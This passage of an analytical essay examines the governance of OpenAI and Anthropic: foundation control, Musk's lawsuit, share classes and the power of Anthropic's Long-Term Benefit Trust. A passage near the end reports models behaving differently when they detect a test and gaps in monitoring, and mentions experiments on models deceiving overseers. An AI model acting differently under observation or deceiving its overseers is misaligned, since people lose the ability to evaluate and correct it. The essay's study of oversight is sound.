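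Fried and Reiter address the objection that foundations control some very successful companies, including Hershey and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. They reply that those foundations need the company's profits to pay for a school or for medical research, so they want much the same thing as investors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation may have to block something profitable. This is a good reply, although the Foundation's 26% stake makes it more like Hershey's trust than they suggest.

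The evidence for this argument is limited to two cases, and the losses at Unilever are hard to attribute to the directors because the company released disappointing results at about the same time. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. An earlier law review article, *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), instead treats the parent company as the threat to Ben & Jerry's mission.

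Both cases also fit a different explanation, that the missions suffered because the guardians had too little power. Unilever could hand over the Israeli business without the directors' consent, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. Guardians with more power might have gotten what they wanted, though that would not reassure investors.

Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI will repeat the events of 2023 soon. Whoever chose the new directors presumably expected them to behave differently, rivals have caught up, engineers can still leave, and the Foundation gains from the company's profits. Critics give mostly the same reasons for thinking that the Foundation will rarely say no.

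### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market listing

Musk, who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement with him. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August. At the trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, and his claims failed because he had filed them too late. The outcome therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to keep it a charity, or whether the 2025 structure honors the charity's purpose. The attorneys general are now the most likely to bring such questions to court. Bracy reports that California's office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, without saying what it concerns.

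In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it expects to be ready for in 2027. Public investors would buy shares in a company whose controlling shareholder has a legal duty to put a charitable mission above the share price. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups to which Bracy belongs, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US listings, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance.

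Fried told Gioino that if the structure hurts the valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms. California would have to agree, because neither side can end its agreement alone. The Foundation's board would presumably have to approve the request too, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would benefit.

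## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic had no charity to place above its company, so it designed a new kind of shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust). Investors choose the directors of an ordinary PBC, but at Anthropic the Trust gives much of that choice to people with no financial stake in the company.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into its first investment documents in 2021 and set up the current one in 2023. The board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

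Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the trust's design, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to how a nonprofit hospital's board chooses its new members. They say trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data.

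The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which at first let it elect one of five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic chose a gradual increase because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought a young firm works best with few overseers. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major actions, so it has time to object through its directors, but it cannot veto them.

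The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees must see that the company responsibly balances profit, the interests of the people it affects and its mission. They may not simply put the mission first, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so on safety questions. The company can take the trustees to court for neglecting their purpose, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public apparently cannot.

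Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow along with the Trust's power. The company reasoned that few people get an experiment like the Trust right on the first try.

### Was the Trust powerless?

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and that a supermajority of stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. The Trust's security depended heavily on the size of that supermajority. If it were 60% and a handful of investors held that much stock, the Trust would last only as long as they tolerated it, whereas a 95% threshold would make it nearly permanent.

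A new charter in September 2026 addressed part of the objection. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter that lets other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares would require the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. Any override provision therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

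That agreement became public with the prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 33 exhibits, next to an agreement with the founders. Anthropic thus answered the complaint about secrecy three years after it announced the Trust.

The complaint about an override still stands, although different people now hold that power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. Both can be right, since founders who lead the company may get employees' agreement more easily than outsiders would.

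The Trust also took most of its four years to fill a majority of the board. It seems to have done so on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. He joined three other Trust appointees, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Jay Kreps, which gave the Trust four of the seven seats. Kreps resigned in May. loops reported that his seat was still empty as of October 7, which left the Trust with only three of the six sitting directors, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was entitled to break ties.

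### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Anthropic (2026) put the offering's size at 1.127 billion shares, or about $94 billion at the offer price. Buyers got Class A stock, one of five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, at one vote a share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
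| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F share is new with the listing, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a majority of the founders decides how the share votes. If they cannot agree, its votes split the way the Class A votes do. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company.

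Founder control is common among technology companies. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. In most such companies, though, founders keep control through extra votes on stock they own, and lose it if they sell enough. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1% of the vote even if they gave away nearly all their stock. The arrangement is partly meant to allow this, because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, so the founders, who hold the most votes, have a financial interest in the company that the trustees do not.

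Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become Class A and gain a vote. Even without a vote, both companies have influence because they supply Anthropic with computing power and money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

The employees' Class E stock mainly serves as a check on changes to the structure. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who leave for a competitor lose it. OpenAI's staff decided the outcome in November 2023 by threatening to quit, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on a few questions. Most Anthropic employees presumably also own stock that pays them when the company does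 well, so they may be cautious about supporting the trust if it wants to give up revenue.

### Who wins a disagreement

Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as "generally" having the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Ortutay explains that the qualification is needed because the Trust alone elects only three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three by a general vote, which the Class F share decides. The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, including Anthropic.

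Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. The trustees believe it could help someone build a biological weapon, but the founders think the safeguards are good enough and want to launch it.

The trustees cannot forbid the launch. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the board and the company's leaders, but otherwise must work through directors. If the Trust's three directors vote to withhold the model and the three the founders elected vote to release it, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

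If the seventh director sides with the founders, the Trust loses by four votes to three. It can replace any of its own three directors, but that wouldn't gain it a vote because all three already side with it. It can remove the seventh director only with the committee's consent, and it has no power over the other three.

A tie would also favor the founders. Managers launch models, so anyone who wants to stop a launch has to win a vote, and a three-to-three tie would let the launch go ahead. The September charter's rule that the chief executive breaks ties would have led to the same result.

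If the seventh director sides with the Trust, the company does not release the model. The founders could not replace that director alone, because the Trust nominates whoever fills the seat. They would have to persuade the employees to help them overrule the Trust, which would be slow and embarrassing for a listed company. The Trust's power therefore depends heavily on who holds this one seat, and the founders also have a say in who that is.

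This count assumes that directors vote the way the people who elected them want, which they have no duty to do. Hastings or Narasimhan might find the founders' engineers more persuasive than the trustees. A founder on the board might change their mind after hearing the testers.

In the reverse case, the trustees and the founders both want to hold the model back and outside investors want it released. The investors have no directors of their own, and they would lose even if they all voted against the founders' candidates. They could sue more easily than before the listing, since $2 million of stock is now enough, but the balancing duty protects a board that has thought the matter through. Selling their shares would push the price down and make staff poorer, and a missed revenue target might cost Anthropic some of Google's money. The board could withstand this pressure, though it would be real.

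The investors' best chance would be an even split among the founders. If all seven vote yes or no, one side always has a majority, but if one abstained and the other six divided evenly, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes. Investors might then fill the three general seats, though they would still need a fourth vote.

So the structure protects the mission much better from outside investors than from the founders. Since the listing, investors would presumably need the founders' help to remove Anthropic's guardians. This bears on Fried and Reiter's view that Anthropic is safer for investors than OpenAI because enough shareholders can remove those guardians.

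### How much the structure can do

Anthropic has made fairly modest claims for the Trust. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". In the prospectus it argues that trustees with little financial exposure to the company are independent enough to check how it balances profit and mission.

The trustees' independence from investors does not guarantee their independence from the founders, who helped select the first trustees. The founders' involvement could preserve the mission or weaken the check. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five chosen people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. A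 Delaware company's board has ultimate authority anyway, but managers make many decisions that never reach it.

Mowshowitz objects more to the kind of body the Trust is than to how it has voted. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them leave, but he thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. Shah still chairs the Trust. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October. All four are accomplished, but none made their name in AI safety, as Christiano had. The directors the Trust has chosen come mostly from running large companies.

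Generalists have some advantages as trustees. A trustee's main job is to pick directors, and Bernanke has more experience than most safety researchers at judging whether powerful people are being honest with him. Trustees can also hire experts. But if the testers and the founders disagree over whether an experiment shows that a model is deceiving its overseers, trustees who cannot judge the experiment themselves will probably defer to the company, whose leading experts include the founders.

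Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, is more concerned with what people outside the company can find out. He accepts that the structure shields directors from the market, and he credits Anthropic with writing its own safety rules and explaining how it applies them, but he thinks the company is weakest at monitoring its own failures. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring misses some deployments, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis compares this with scandals from Enron to FTX, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. He proposes independent evaluation and notes that Anthropic is working to develop an evaluator.

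This seems the most useful of the criticisms, because it applies no matter who has the votes. OpenAI's 2023 board had plenty of legal power but too little information. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to information, but they must know what to ask for. An evaluator who reported to the Trust as well as to management could help with that and would also supply some of the expertise that Mowshowitz finds missing, though it would not give the Trust a fourth vote.

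Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, is skeptical of corporate promises to serve people other than shareholders, which he and Lucian Bebchuk called "illusory" in 2020. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with him what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Such skeptics usually look at incentives, and by that standard the Trust is a partial answer, because it changes who can reappoint some of the directors but does nothing about managers' and employees' stock or about competition. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

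### Decisions that cost money

Anthropic has given up revenue for its stated principles at least twice in 2026. In the spring it held back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and then released it selectively. The founders' letter in the prospectus describes withholding its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

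The other case was a dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic fought to keep its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Keeping the ban is the kind of choice PBC status is meant to protect, since many of the people whom surveillance would harm are not Anthropic's customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's duty to balance other interests could lead some investors to discount the stock.

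But an ordinary company might have made the same choice. Gadinis observes that Anthropic sells trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drugmakers, and a company with such customers has commercial reasons to keep its word.

The Trust is also not known to have been involved in the Pentagon dispute. Gadinis credits the company with the stand and describes no part for the board or the trustees. They may well have discussed it in private, as boards usually do. But the founders wanted to take that stand and to hold back Mythos, so the trustees had no need to overrule anyone in either case.
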